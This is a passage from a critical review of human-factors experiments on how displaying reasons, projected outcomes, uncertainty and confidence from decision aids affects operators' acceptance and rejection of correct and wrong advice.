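The two descriptions may cover different experiments or describe the same one differently. In both, performance was best with the fullest display and responses were slower, so those findings are reasonably secure. But only the 2020 description includes a comparison with the plan alone. Stowers and colleagues' work is therefore weaker support for adding reasons to a plan than for adding uncertainty to reasons.

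It is also unclear why decisions took longer in the replication but not in the original experiment. The overview suggests that participants spent more time reading. The layout may have contributed, since the replication moved most of the extra information from the map to a separate area below it, where it appeared as text and sliding scales. If so, a better layout might avoid some of the delay.

Participants didn't necessarily like the display that helped them most. In the replication, according to Bhaskara, they rated usability highest for the version with projected outcomes and lowest for the version that also showed uncertainty. The early report she reviewed gave no statistical tests for these ratings. If the pattern is real, designers who choose a display by asking users which one they prefer could easily pick one that helps them less.

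### Rerouting a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, to test the effect of adding a reason of a few words to an aid's recommendation. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles: a manned ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. As the convoy moved through a simulated urban area, they watched for threats and dealt with messages from their commanders. An aid called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route, and the participant had to decide whether to take it.

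Each participant worked with one of three kinds of message. Bhaskara gives these examples:

| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| Plan only | "Change to convoy path recommended" |
| Plan and reason | The same, followed by "Activity in area: Dense Fog" |
| Plan, reason and age of report | The same, followed by "Time of Report: 1 [h]" |

In both experiments, icons on the map marked possible events along the convoy's current route, and a commander confirmed whether there was any activity there. Participants in the first experiment knew nothing about the alternative route, while in the second the map also marked possible events along it.

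Wright and colleagues were mainly interested in complacency, which in this task meant accepting RoboLeader's recommendation without enough thought. In the first experiment, participants who received the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who received only the plan, and were no more likely to reject correct ones. Decision times and overall workload did not differ significantly either, so the reason seems to have reduced misuse with little or no downside.

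In a score that combines all the decisions, the group given the reason did only marginally better than the plan-only group. The reason improved performance when RoboLeader was wrong, but the benefit looks smaller in the combined score because that also includes the occasions when RoboLeader was right, on which the groups performed about equally.

Stating the reason may have helped by giving participants a specific claim to check. "Change to convoy path recommended" is hard to dispute, but a participant can compare a statement about fog with the map and the commander's message. The experiment did not directly test whether this is why the reason helped.

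The group that also saw the age of the report accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the group that saw only the reason, and did about as badly as the plan-only group. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog might still be accurate, or the fog might have lifted, and participants could not tell which from the message. They may therefore have simply followed RoboLeader's recommendation.

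Bhaskara instead suggests that the participants may have had too much information. That seems less likely, because the addition was a single short line and decisions took no longer. But the experiment doesn't show whether ambiguity or too much information was the cause. To find out, researchers would need another group whose messages included an extra line of the same length but with a clear meaning, such as a statement that the report was still valid. They could also train participants in how quickly different kinds of report go out of date. It makes sense to show a report's age to soldiers who know how to use it, so this result is a poor reason to leave it off every display.

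Participants' opinions of the display were again a poor indicator of its usefulness. Those who saw the reason without its age accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but they gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores and found the system less usable than the other groups did. The evidence on trust is mixed. The overall test found no significant difference among the three groups, but a test for a curved pattern was significant (p = .046), and the group that saw the reason without its age trusted RoboLeader significantly less than the group that saw both the reason and its age.

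In the second experiment, reasons had little effect on complacency. Participants could see possible events on both routes and compare the routes for themselves, so they had less need to know what RoboLeader had detected. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, since participants who saw it performed worse and decided faster.

Together, the experiments suggest that reasons are most useful to operators who know little about the situation, though this conclusion depends on comparing different groups of people in separate experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with Mercado and colleagues' results, in which reasons helped students who had useful information of their own. The usefulness of reasons may depend on whether operators already have enough information to choose. Participants who could see both routes could choose between them without RoboLeader's reasons. Mercado and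 colleagues' students had messages that exposed a flaw in some plans, but they still needed to know what each plan depended on.

Individual differences seemed to matter more in the second experiment. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when they saw reasons for the plan, but not when they saw only the plan. The overview of the programme concludes that the reasons hurt this group more than they helped anyone else. If this held up, it would mean that a display can improve the average operator's decisions while making some people's worse. But the researchers divided participants into high and low scorers on five traits, including spatial ability and working memory, and examined several outcomes for each. Some differences would probably appear by chance in that many comparisons, so this one needs to be tested in a new experiment.

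### Diverting airliners

All these participants chose routes or vehicles in tasks they had only just learned. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied 12 commercial pilots, 11 of whom had flown more than 10,000 hours. Working at a simulated ground station, the pilots had to find landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their planned destinations. They completed six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft in each.

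NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, taking into account factors such as weather, terrain and the length of the runway. The pilots used three versions of it, in two scenarios each:

- The basic version gave the recommended runway, its length, the type of approach and the distance.
- The next version added the probability that the aircraft would land successfully at the first attempt.
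- The fullest version also explained that probability, with statements about the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing.

With every version, the pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation. They could also ask the planner to evaluate a different airport.

The probability is a projected outcome, not a measure of confidence in the advice. A runway with a 55% chance of a successful landing may be the right choice if every other runway is worse. In each scenario, half the aircraft had a best option with a 40% to 65% chance of success, while the other half had an option with at least an 80% chance.

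This experiment adds the projected outcome before the reasons, reversing the usual order. Comparing the basic version with the next one therefore shows what operators gain from seeing the plan and its projected outcome without the reasons. Chen and colleagues suggested this combination for people in a hurry. The last step shows what the reasons add for operators who already have the projected outcome.

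The pilots' trust in the planner rose across the three versions and was highest with the reasons, F(2, 22) = 4.39, p ≈ .025. The test compares the three versions overall, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the reasons and how much from the probability.

Checking is easier to separate. The table gives the share of aircraft for which pilots looked up the weather or charts for the recommended runway and the share for which they explored other airports.

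| | Runway only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the recommendation, safer landings | about 62% | 28–34% | 28–34% |
| Checked the recommendation, riskier landings | 65% | 41–44% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports, safer landings | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other airports, riskier landings | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots who saw that a landing had a high probability of success were about half as likely to check the recommendation or look elsewhere. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no part in pilots' decisions to check.

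The pilots behaved differently when the landing was risky. They were still less inclined to check the recommendation than with the basic version, which suggests they believed the planner's estimate. But they continued to explore other airports about three-quarters of the time. Sadler and colleagues suggest the pilots trusted the planner to estimate risk but not to find the best alternative.

A simpler explanation is that the reasons did not tell pilots what they needed to know. They explained why this runway had a 55% chance of success, but a pilot with a doubtful landing wants to know why the planner did not choose somewhere else. That requires the chances at the next-best airports, which pilots had to ask for one at a time. At least one pilot also did not learn from the explanations how the planner worked, and recommended in an interview afterwards that it adopt a decision method practically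 identical to the one it already used.

According to the paper's abstract, the pilots' final choices agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but the test in the results section found no significant effect (p > .10). Agreement was high, between 73% and 95% depending on the version and the risk. For the safer landings, five pilots accepted every recommendation with the basic version, eight when it added the probability, and seven when it also added the reasons. For the riskier landings, the figures were five, six and two. With only 12 pilots, the study could have missed a real effect in either direction.

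Higher agreement would not have meant better decisions. Every recommendation was the best available according to the planner's own calculation, and the experimenters planted no errors, so there were no wrong recommendations from which to calculate a correct rejection rate. Pilots who skipped the weather broadcasts saved time and apparently lost nothing. The results don't show whether those pilots would have caught a mistake, which matters more in an emergency.

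### Interpreting cumulative displays

Researchers often call the displays in such experiments low, medium and high transparency. Bhaskara concludes from her review that adding reasons generally improved performance, but that adding still more information did not reliably improve it further and sometimes made it worse. Because the additions were very different, these findings may not identify a best amount of transparency.

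| Task | What the fullest display added | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two plans | Uncertainty about particular factors | Participants rejected more wrong plans |
| Rerouting a convoy, first experiment | The age of a report | Participants accepted more wrong recommendations |
| Diverting airliners | Reasons for a probability of success | Checking hardly changed |
| Guiding a foot patrol, second experiment | A forecast of supplies used over the whole mission | Participants used more fuel |

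The foot-patrol task comes from an earlier pair of experiments by Wright's team, which Bhaskara reviews. Participants chose between three routes at each checkpoint and tried to use as few resources as possible. Even the sparsest display showed more than the plan, because it coloured the routes red, yellow or green according to how much time or energy they would take. In the second experiment, participants used the most fuel with the colours alone and the least when they also had text and graphs explaining the reasons. Adding the forecast made them use more fuel again, though still less than with the colours alone. Battery use did not follow this pattern, nor did resource use in the first experiment. The results are at most a hint that forecasts can worsen performance.

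Mixed results are to be expected when the added information varies so much in kind. They do not show that operators do best with a moderate amount of information. A timestamp that confused people in one task is not evidence against a warning about uncertainty that helped them in another.

Even within a single experiment, a cumulative design leaves the cause of a gain open. When Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty to a display with reasons, the correct rejection rate rose from 67% to 81%. The warnings may have been useful by themselves, or only to people who could also see the reasons. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fourth display with the plan and the uncertainty but no reasons. If x is the correct rejection rate with that display, the extra effect of having reasons and uncertainty together is:

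(81 − 67) − (x − 55)

The first bracket is what uncertainty adds for people who are shown the reasons, and the second is what it adds for people who aren't. Three hypothetical values of x show how much the result depends on the missing display.

| x | Extra effect of the combination | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 14 points | Uncertainty helps only people who also have the reasons |
| 69% | 0 points | Reasons and uncertainty help independently |
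| 81% | −12 points | Uncertainty is enough, and reasons add nothing to it |

The published results are compatible with all three rows. The top row seems the most plausible for this display, because a remark about fog and speed means little to someone who does not know that speed was a reason for the plan. But a designer with a small screen would want to know whether the bottom row is true, because the display could then omit the reasons.

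The amount of information could also matter, whatever its content. A fuller screen may keep people looking at a recommendation for longer, giving them more time to notice a problem. This could explain the results of the replication by Stowers and colleagues, in which decisions were both better and slower. It is less likely to explain the results of Mercado and colleagues' experiment, in which decision times did not rise significantly. Researchers could test this explanation by making people with a sparse display wait before they answer, or by filling the extra space with text that only repeats the plan.

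The levels also overlap. In the replication, one statement of uncertainty about a search included the sentence "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". That assumption is part of the rationale, since the plan depends on it, yet it appeared only on the display that was supposed to add uncertainty. Some of the benefit the researchers credit to uncertainty may therefore have come from a more complete set of reasons. Something similar may have happened in the study of the supply-carrying robot, where people understood the robot's reasons better once the display also showed projected outcomes.

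Comparing a plan alone with a plan plus reasons is less vulnerable to these problems, because the two differ in only one kind of content. The convoy experiment isolates the effect of reasons particularly well, since its two messages differed by a few words. But it tested only people who had no projected outcome, and the pilots' behaviour suggests that reasons may help much less when people have one.

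Testing every combination would answer these questions, but it would require eight displays, because reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty could each be present or absent. At eight missions per display, each participant would have to complete 64 missions instead of the 24 in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Starting with the full display and removing one element at a time would require only four displays, and it would show designers which parts of a crowded screen operators could do without.

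## Information that lets an operator check the advice

The mistakes an operator is supposed to catch determine what a designer can safely leave off a crowded screen. An explanation can help someone catch a mistake only if it looks different when the mistake is there. Suppose an aid gives travel time 80% of the weight in choosing a vehicle, but fails to count some traffic on the route. The traffic would be missing from a list of the factors the aid counted, whereas a screen showing the 80% would look the same whether or not the aid had counted it.

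The operator also needs something to compare the explanation with. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants could check a message about fog against a map and a commander's report. If the map had drawn on the same faulty sensor as the recommendation, the two would have agreed and both been wrong. The comparison should take less effort than making the whole decision again, or the operator gains little from the aid.

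### A missing symbol above a bar

Researchers at the University of Western Australia designed the two-vehicle task so that students could make this kind of comparison. Four yellow symbols on the map stand for conditions such as thunderstorms. Each symbol has a letter beside it for the criterion it affects (T for time to destination, D for discoverability, F for fuel consumption), along with a plus or minus sign and an amount. A condition affects a vehicle only if its symbol lies on that vehicle's route. A separate window lists the same conditions in words. A student who ignores the aid can therefore still find the better vehicle by adding and subtracting.

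The bar graphs in the detailed display show how the aid did this arithmetic, with a symbol and an amount for each condition it counted. They also show a vehicle's original and final scores, and a shorter bar is better.

A hypothetical mission shows how this information can expose a mistake. Travel time carries 80% of the weight, so the faster vehicle is the right choice. Vehicle 1 would normally take 12 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 14, but traffic adds 5 minutes to vehicle 1's trip, bringing it to 17. Vehicle 2 is therefore better, but the aid does not account for the traffic and recommends vehicle 1.

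The student can't detect this mistake on a plan-only screen, because a recommendation of vehicle 1 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. On the detailed display, vehicle 1 has a bar of 12 with no traffic symbol above it, but the map shows a traffic symbol marked "+5" on vehicle 1's route. The student can see the mismatch without calculating anything. The table shows this error alongside three other ways the aid could treat the traffic.

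| How the aid treats the traffic | Vehicle 1's final score | Recommendation | What appears above vehicle 1's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 minutes | 17 | Vehicle 2 (right) | Traffic symbol, +5 |
| Misses it | 12 | Vehicle 1 (wrong) | No traffic symbol |
| Adds 1 minute | 13 | Vehicle 1 (wrong) | Traffic symbol, +1 |
| Adds 4 minutes | 16 | Vehicle 2 (right) | Traffic symbol, +4 |

The error in the last row is harmless, because 16 minutes is still longer than 14. Tatasciore and colleagues say they included missions like this so that students would not choose the other vehicle as soon as they noticed a mistake. A student who finds an error still has to work out whether it is large enough to change the answer.

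A display with only the final scores would also contain evidence of the missed traffic. The student could add 5 to 12, get 17, and notice that the bar stops at 12. This is easy with one condition, but up to three conditions can matter in a mission, and they affect different criteria. The student would have to redo each sum to check whether any score was wrong.

The mistake is visible on the detailed display but not prominent. The aid's wrong score also gives vehicle 1 the shorter bar, a green outline around that bar, and the label "Better" in a table beside the graph. These all support the wrong recommendation, and the only sign against it is an empty space where a symbol should be. A student who looks only for the green outline will think the advice has been confirmed. Software that could flag any condition the aid has left out, as a designer might want, could also correct the aid.

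### Detailed and less detailed displays at two levels of reliability

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested how much the extra detail helps. Its 193 participants, students and members of the public, each completed 120 missions, with up to a minute per mission. About half saw the detailed display, which the paper calls high transparency. The others saw a medium-transparency version with the "Better" and "Poorer" labels and the final scores, but without the symbols or the amounts added and subtracted. In each half, some participants had an aid that was 65% reliable and others had one that was 90% reliable.

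The experiment used an unusually strict definition of reliability. The aid counted as reliable on a mission only if all its information was accurate, so even a harmless error counted against it. As a result, it recommended the right vehicle somewhat more often than its reliability levels of 65% and 90% suggest.

The definition of a hit was strict too. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate, and accepting a correct recommendation counted as a hit only if that judgement was right. A correct rejection required only choosing the other vehicle, because a wrong recommendation always came with inaccurate information. In the table, figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's reported averages and test statistics.

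| Aid's reliability | Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Medium | about 83% | about 67% |
| 65% | High | about 93% | 76% |
| 90% | Medium | about 92% | 67% |
| 90% | High | about 94% | 65% |

With the less reliable aid, the detailed display raised the hit rate by about ten percentage points. Averaged over both levels of reliability, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds with the detailed display and 18.0 seconds with the medium one, and participants rated their workload lower with the detailed display (53.0 against 57.6 out of 100). In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues also found the detailed display quicker and easier to use than the medium one. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a similar result from a simulated mission with a helicopter and unmanned aircraft, in which more transparent displays helped people judge faster whether the aid's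 plans were valid.

Some of the time saved may have come from the green outlines, which were also missing from the medium display. They show at a glance which vehicle the aid rates better on each criterion, but they don't help a student check whether the aid is right. Testing a version with the symbols and amounts but no outlines would show how much of the benefit comes from being able to check the calculation.

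The researchers conclude that the detailed display prevented the disuse associated with an unreliable aid. This is hard to establish because, under their strict definition, participants who chose the recommended vehicle but misjudged the accuracy of the information did not score a hit, even though this is not disuse. The researchers repeated their analysis on 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability and found the same effects or stronger ones, so the lower hit rate does not simply reflect the less reliable aid's larger number of harmless errors. But participants who had learned to expect errors may have called accurate information inaccurate while still choosing the right vehicle. The result is therefore better evidence that the display helped people judge the aid's information than that it stopped them rejecting good advice.

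If the detailed display makes errors visible, participants should reject more of the aid's wrong recommendations. The correct rejection rate was about nine percentage points higher with the detailed display when the aid was 65% reliable, but two points lower when it was 90% reliable. Neither the overall effect of the display nor its interaction with reliability was statistically significant (p = .12 for the interaction), so the improvement with the less reliable aid could be due to chance. Among participants with the detailed display, the correct rejection rate was significantly lower with the more reliable aid than with the less reliable one. The paper reports p = .02 for this difference, which corresponds to a one-tailed test; the two-tailed value is about .04.

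The rates for the more reliable aid are also imprecise because each participant had few chances to reject a wrong recommendation. Only 12 of the aid's 120 missions contained an error, and some of those errors may have been harmless.

Even so, these participants accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations, although the evidence was on the screen and they had to judge the accuracy of the information on every mission. The paper suggests that they examined the display less closely because the aid was usually right. Their instructions also called the aid "highly reliable", while the other participants' instructions called theirs "only reasonably reliable". The experiment did not record where people looked, so some may also have examined the calculation without understanding it.

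Results from related experiments are also inconsistent. In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues, who also tested labels showing the aid's confidence, found that the fuller display raised the hit rate but hardly changed the correct rejection rate. In their 2025 experiments, which also let students choose how much detail to see, the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate, though accuracy did improve in the team's pooled analysis of its work.

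### Two accounts of one experiment

Bhaskara and colleagues published another experiment with unmanned vehicles in 2021, and later papers appear to report opposite results from it. Tatasciore and colleagues say it found that more transparency made participants more biased towards accepting the aid's advice, lowered their correct rejection rate and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues say that transparency improved the accuracy of decisions in what seems to be the same experiment. In their description, participants chose between two plans from an aid called the Recommender, based on the time to reach a search area, the time needed to search it and fuel consumption.

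Both accounts could be correct, because overall accuracy can rise while sensitivity (d′) falls. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. With a sparse display, operators accept 75% of its correct recommendations and reject 75% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 75% and their d′ is 1.35. With a fuller display, they accept 92% of the correct recommendations but reject only 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to about 82%, while d′ falls to about 1.15. They are more accurate because they accept more of the advice and most of it is right, even though they have become worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

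These numbers are hypothetical, and neither summary gives the hit and correct rejection rates that would show whether this happened. One of the summaries may be wrong. If Tatasciore and colleagues' account is right, the experiment is a clear case of additional information making people less able to catch errors, even if their overall accuracy improved.

### Explanations that leave the error hidden

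Some explanations describe how an aid treats every case. An aid might display feature weights, which show how much each input counts, or decision rules, such as replacing a machine part whenever its temperature passes a limit. Operators can use these to spot wrong priorities. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, for example, students could see that a plan had been chosen for speed when the commander wanted coverage. But a rule about temperature doesn't show whether the temperature reading is correct.

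Rajabiyazdi and colleagues tested both kinds of content with a maintenance aid. They gave 24 engineering students feature weights, decision rules or both, and found no benefit. This fits the idea that an explanation must make the error visible to help, but an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) compared raw data that could reveal an aid's errors with raw data that could not. In two online experiments, students read a forecast of the next day's snowfall and decided whether to close a school, which was supposed to close if at least 6 inches fell. They then learned how much snow had fallen. Each student made 20 decisions with forecasters that led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time.

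For half of these decisions, the forecast came with the data it was based on. Icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure were red if the reading suggested heavy snow and black if it suggested light snow. A map also showed whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school.

In the noisy-weather experiment (208 participants), these data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, because the forecaster had used the data correctly but the weather had turned out differently. In the miscalculation experiment (163 participants), the data matched the snowfall that followed. If the forecaster had wrongly predicted 4 inches, the icons and map might indicate 6, so a student who understood them could in principle catch the error.

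| | Noisy weather | Miscalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Could the raw data expose a wrong forecast? | No | In principle |
| Effect of the data on accuracy | Lower (p < .001) | No significant effect (p = .29) |
| Effect on how often students followed the forecast | No significant effect (p = .82) | Followed it less often (p < .001) |
| Students who preferred having the data | 78% | 84% |

The fall in accuracy with noisy weather was fairly large. A student who would otherwise have been right 70% of the time would be right about 62% of the time. In the miscalculation experiment, the corresponding estimate is a rise from 70% to about 72%, which could easily be chance.

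Differences in the forecasts, rather than the uninformative data, may explain why students did worse when shown that data. Each condition had its own fixed list of forecasts, so the decisions students faced with raw data were not the same as those they faced without it. One difference involved forecasts of exactly 6 inches, which students were especially likely to doubt because the school should stay open if even slightly less snow falls. A hypothetical student who ignores the raw data, keeps the school open whenever the forecast is exactly 6 inches, and follows every other forecast would get the following scores on Short's lists.

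| Forecaster's reliability | List used without raw data | List used with raw data |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% |

This student would do worse on the decisions that came with raw data, even without looking at the data. Few students would have followed the strategy so consistently, but a weaker tendency to doubt forecasts of 6 inches would still shift the scores in the same direction. The noisy-weather experiment is therefore poor evidence that the data did any harm.

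Comparing the two experiments is more informative. Short describes their methods as the same except for what the raw data matched, so the difference between the lists should have affected both. That difference may also have hidden a benefit in the miscalculation experiment, where the data would have had to make up for a harder list before accuracy could rise.

Short reports p = .07 for the difference in accuracy between the experiments. The thesis doesn't specify whether this compares students' overall accuracy or the effect of the raw data, and only the second comparison tests whether data help more when they can expose errors. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the data had a better effect in the miscalculation experiment when the forecaster was 70% reliable. The two effects differ by about 0.45 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.14, p ≈ .001). With the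 90% reliable forecaster, the difference is 0.26 (standard error 0.18), which could well be chance. The calculation assumes the main estimates refer to the 70% groups, as they would under the statistical software's default settings.

This supports the idea that an explanation is more useful when it exposes errors, but only weakly. The two experiments had different participants, whom Short did not randomly assign between them, and even data that could expose errors did not make students significantly more accurate than the forecast alone.

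In the miscalculation experiment, the students seem to have learned something from the data, but not enough to make many more correct decisions. They disagreed with the forecast more often when they had the data, yet their accuracy stayed about the same, so about half of the additional disagreements must have been right. With the less reliable forecaster, random disagreements would have been right only 30% of the time.

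One likely obstacle was that the data were hard to read. Students did not know how many inches each number of heavy-snow signs represented, and the signs were ambiguous even to someone who did know. Two signs stood for 4 to 6 inches and three stood for 6 to 8. All the forecasts that led to wrong decisions were off by two inches, so a student who saw a forecast of 4 inches and two signs of heavy snow could not rule out a fall of 6. Some participants said the data were confusing. In the two-vehicle task, by contrast, a "+1" on the graph and a "+5" on the map can only mean the aid has made a mistake.

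In both experiments, more than half of the students thought the forecasts shown with the raw data were more accurate, although forecasts with and without it were equally reliable. Students also gave individual forecasts higher trust ratings when they had the data, even in the noisy-weather experiment, where it could not reveal any errors. Showing people the data behind a recommendation can therefore make them more confident in it without giving them a way to check it.

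If a forecast was wrong because of the weather itself, students had no calculation error to find, so a clearer display of the same data would not have helped. Students would have benefited more from knowing how often a forecast of 6 inches is followed by less than 6 inches of snow, which would at least have shown them when the decision was close to a coin toss.

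## Confidence and uncertainty

Operators who cannot check a recommendation directly may still benefit from knowing how likely it is to be wrong. A display can show uncertainty about the surroundings, about one recommendation, or about the aid in general, and each should affect an operator differently.

| Type of information | Example | What an operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the surroundings | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | Check whether the plan still works if fog slows the vehicle badly |
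| Confidence in one recommendation | "Somewhat confident", meaning 60% | Check this recommendation more closely than others, or reject it more readily |
| Overall reliability, stated in advance | Right on 75% of missions | Settle on a general readiness to accept the aid's advice |

A remark about fog shows where a mistake might be, so it could improve an operator's sensitivity. A confidence label gives the odds of a mistake but not its location. It most directly affects the operator's threshold for accepting advice, which can change from one recommendation to the next. A statement of overall reliability also affects the threshold, but in the same way for every mission.

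A model's overall reliability may influence trust more than its confidence does. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's trust in a model depended much more on its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed than on its confidence in each prediction. But operators cannot tell from an overall reliability figure which recommendations to doubt.

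### Confidence labels in the two-vehicle task

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels as well as the two displays. Of the 131 students, 67 saw a label with every recommendation and 64 saw no labels. The researchers told the first group that "highly confident" meant the aid was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These figures were accurate, because in each block of 100 missions the aid was right on 45 of the 50 marked "highly confident" and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat confident". Its overall accuracy was 75%.

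Each student completed one block with the sparser display (the plan and the criteria's weights) and one with the fuller display.

| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser display, no labels | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Sparser display, labels | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| Fuller display, no labels | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Fuller display, labels | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

The fuller display raised average sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15. One of the paper's tables swaps the two average hit rates. Students also made correct decisions about one second faster with the fuller display and rated their workload slightly lower. The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, or on trust or usability.

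However, students did pay attention to the labels. The next table covers only the group that saw them. The accuracy figures are calculated from the average hit and correct rejection rates.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to make correct decisions | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
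| Overall accuracy | about 82% | about 88% |

When the aid was highly confident, students decided faster and accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in sensitivity (p = .29), and the paper does not test overall accuracy. On the high-confidence missions, students would have scored slightly higher, at 90%, if they had accepted all the advice.

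Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the labels and the fuller display worked well together. On missions labelled "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations with the sparser display and 75% with the fuller one. The researchers had expected the combination to help because the label could prompt students to look for a mistake in the bar graphs.

### Why a label can change bias but not sensitivity

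All 50 highly confident recommendations in a block carried the same label, so the label could not help a student tell the 45 correct ones from the five wrong ones. It only indicated the odds that the aid was right, which were nine to one, compared with three to two on the other missions. With better odds, it makes sense to accept a recommendation on weaker evidence. This lowers the threshold, making c more negative but leaving d′ the same.

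Signal detection theory also gives the threshold that would produce the most correct decisions. If p is the probability that the advice is right, the best value of c is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For a student with a d′ of 1.85, this is about −0.22 when the aid is somewhat confident and −1.19 when it is highly confident. The students' averages were −0.23 and −0.53, so they were about as cautious as they should have been with the weaker recommendations and too cautious with the stronger ones. The comparison for the stronger recommendations is rough because each display had only five wrong recommendations marked "highly confident", so the correction for rates of 0% or 100% would often have distorted c.

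Even perfect use of the labels would have helped only slightly. A student with a d′ of 2 who always used the best threshold would be right on 87.3% of missions without labels and 88.8% with them. The labels would also raise d′ calculated over all the missions together to about 2.2, because they sort the missions into those more and less likely to succeed. An experiment of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting that increase in d′. The null result therefore rules out a large benefit from these labels, but not one this small.

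A confidence label could also raise sensitivity (d′) if it led people to check doubtful advice more effectively. Students spent longer on missions labelled "somewhat confident", but their sensitivity was not significantly higher. This may be partly because the researchers chose at random which correct and which wrong recommendations got that label, so it had no connection with anything on the map. A real aid might be less confident because, say, three storms lay along a route, and an operator who noticed the storms would know what to check.

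### Pilots flying into ice

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network decision aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

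Pilots who saw updates on the aid's confidence in each case had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than pilots who were given only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to how often the aid was right when it was less confident. In the icing experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore improve their decisions by rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the two-vehicle task, the aid was right 60% of the time when it was only somewhat confident, so a student who always rejected that advice would have been wrong on most of those missions.

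The pilots' rule also led them to reject low-confidence advice that was correct. But they had another advantage over the students, because they could see how the aircraft responded and change their minds. Some of the benefit may have come from learning mid-approach that the aid had become less confident, which a fixed label cannot show.

### Ratings on a colour-judgement task

An aid's ratings can be very informative and still make no difference. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to decide whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split averaged 52% to 48%. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

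In two of the three experiments, the aid gave a colour and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the other experiment, the aid gave only the colour. In this task, d′ measures how well people told orange images from blue ones.

| Experiment | Participants | What the aid gave | Gain in d′ from using the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
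| 1 | 40 | Colour and rating | 0.48 |
| 2 | 37 | Colour only | 0.55 |
| 3 | 36 | Colour and rating, with points for correct answers | 0.58 |

The ratings had no detectable benefit. In all three experiments, accuracy rose from about 84% without the aid to about 90% with it, but participants would have done better by accepting everything the aid proposed.

Participants could have done better still by relying on their own judgement when the aid's confidence rating was below 0.5 and accepting its answer otherwise. They would then have been right about 95% of the time, assuming they were as accurate on the low-rated images as on the others. Based on the paper's description of how the ratings were generated, a rating of 2.14 corresponded to a 99.8% chance that the aid was right, and a rating of 0.2 to about 65%. Around two-thirds of the aid's errors had ratings below 0.5, although only about one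 image in seven was rated that low.

Participants were not told how to convert a rating into a probability, but this does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal descriptions, and people performed about equally well with all of them. The researchers suggest in the 2017 paper that participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort. The aid's message was shown for one second before the image appeared, so participants had to remember the rating while examining the dots.

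### Confidence from AI systems

Recent experiments with simulated AI systems have separated two properties of confidence, calibration and discrimination. An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its confidence is discriminating if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 75% of questions and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to accept.

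In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much discrimination matters. They showed 110 people three-second animations of moving dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

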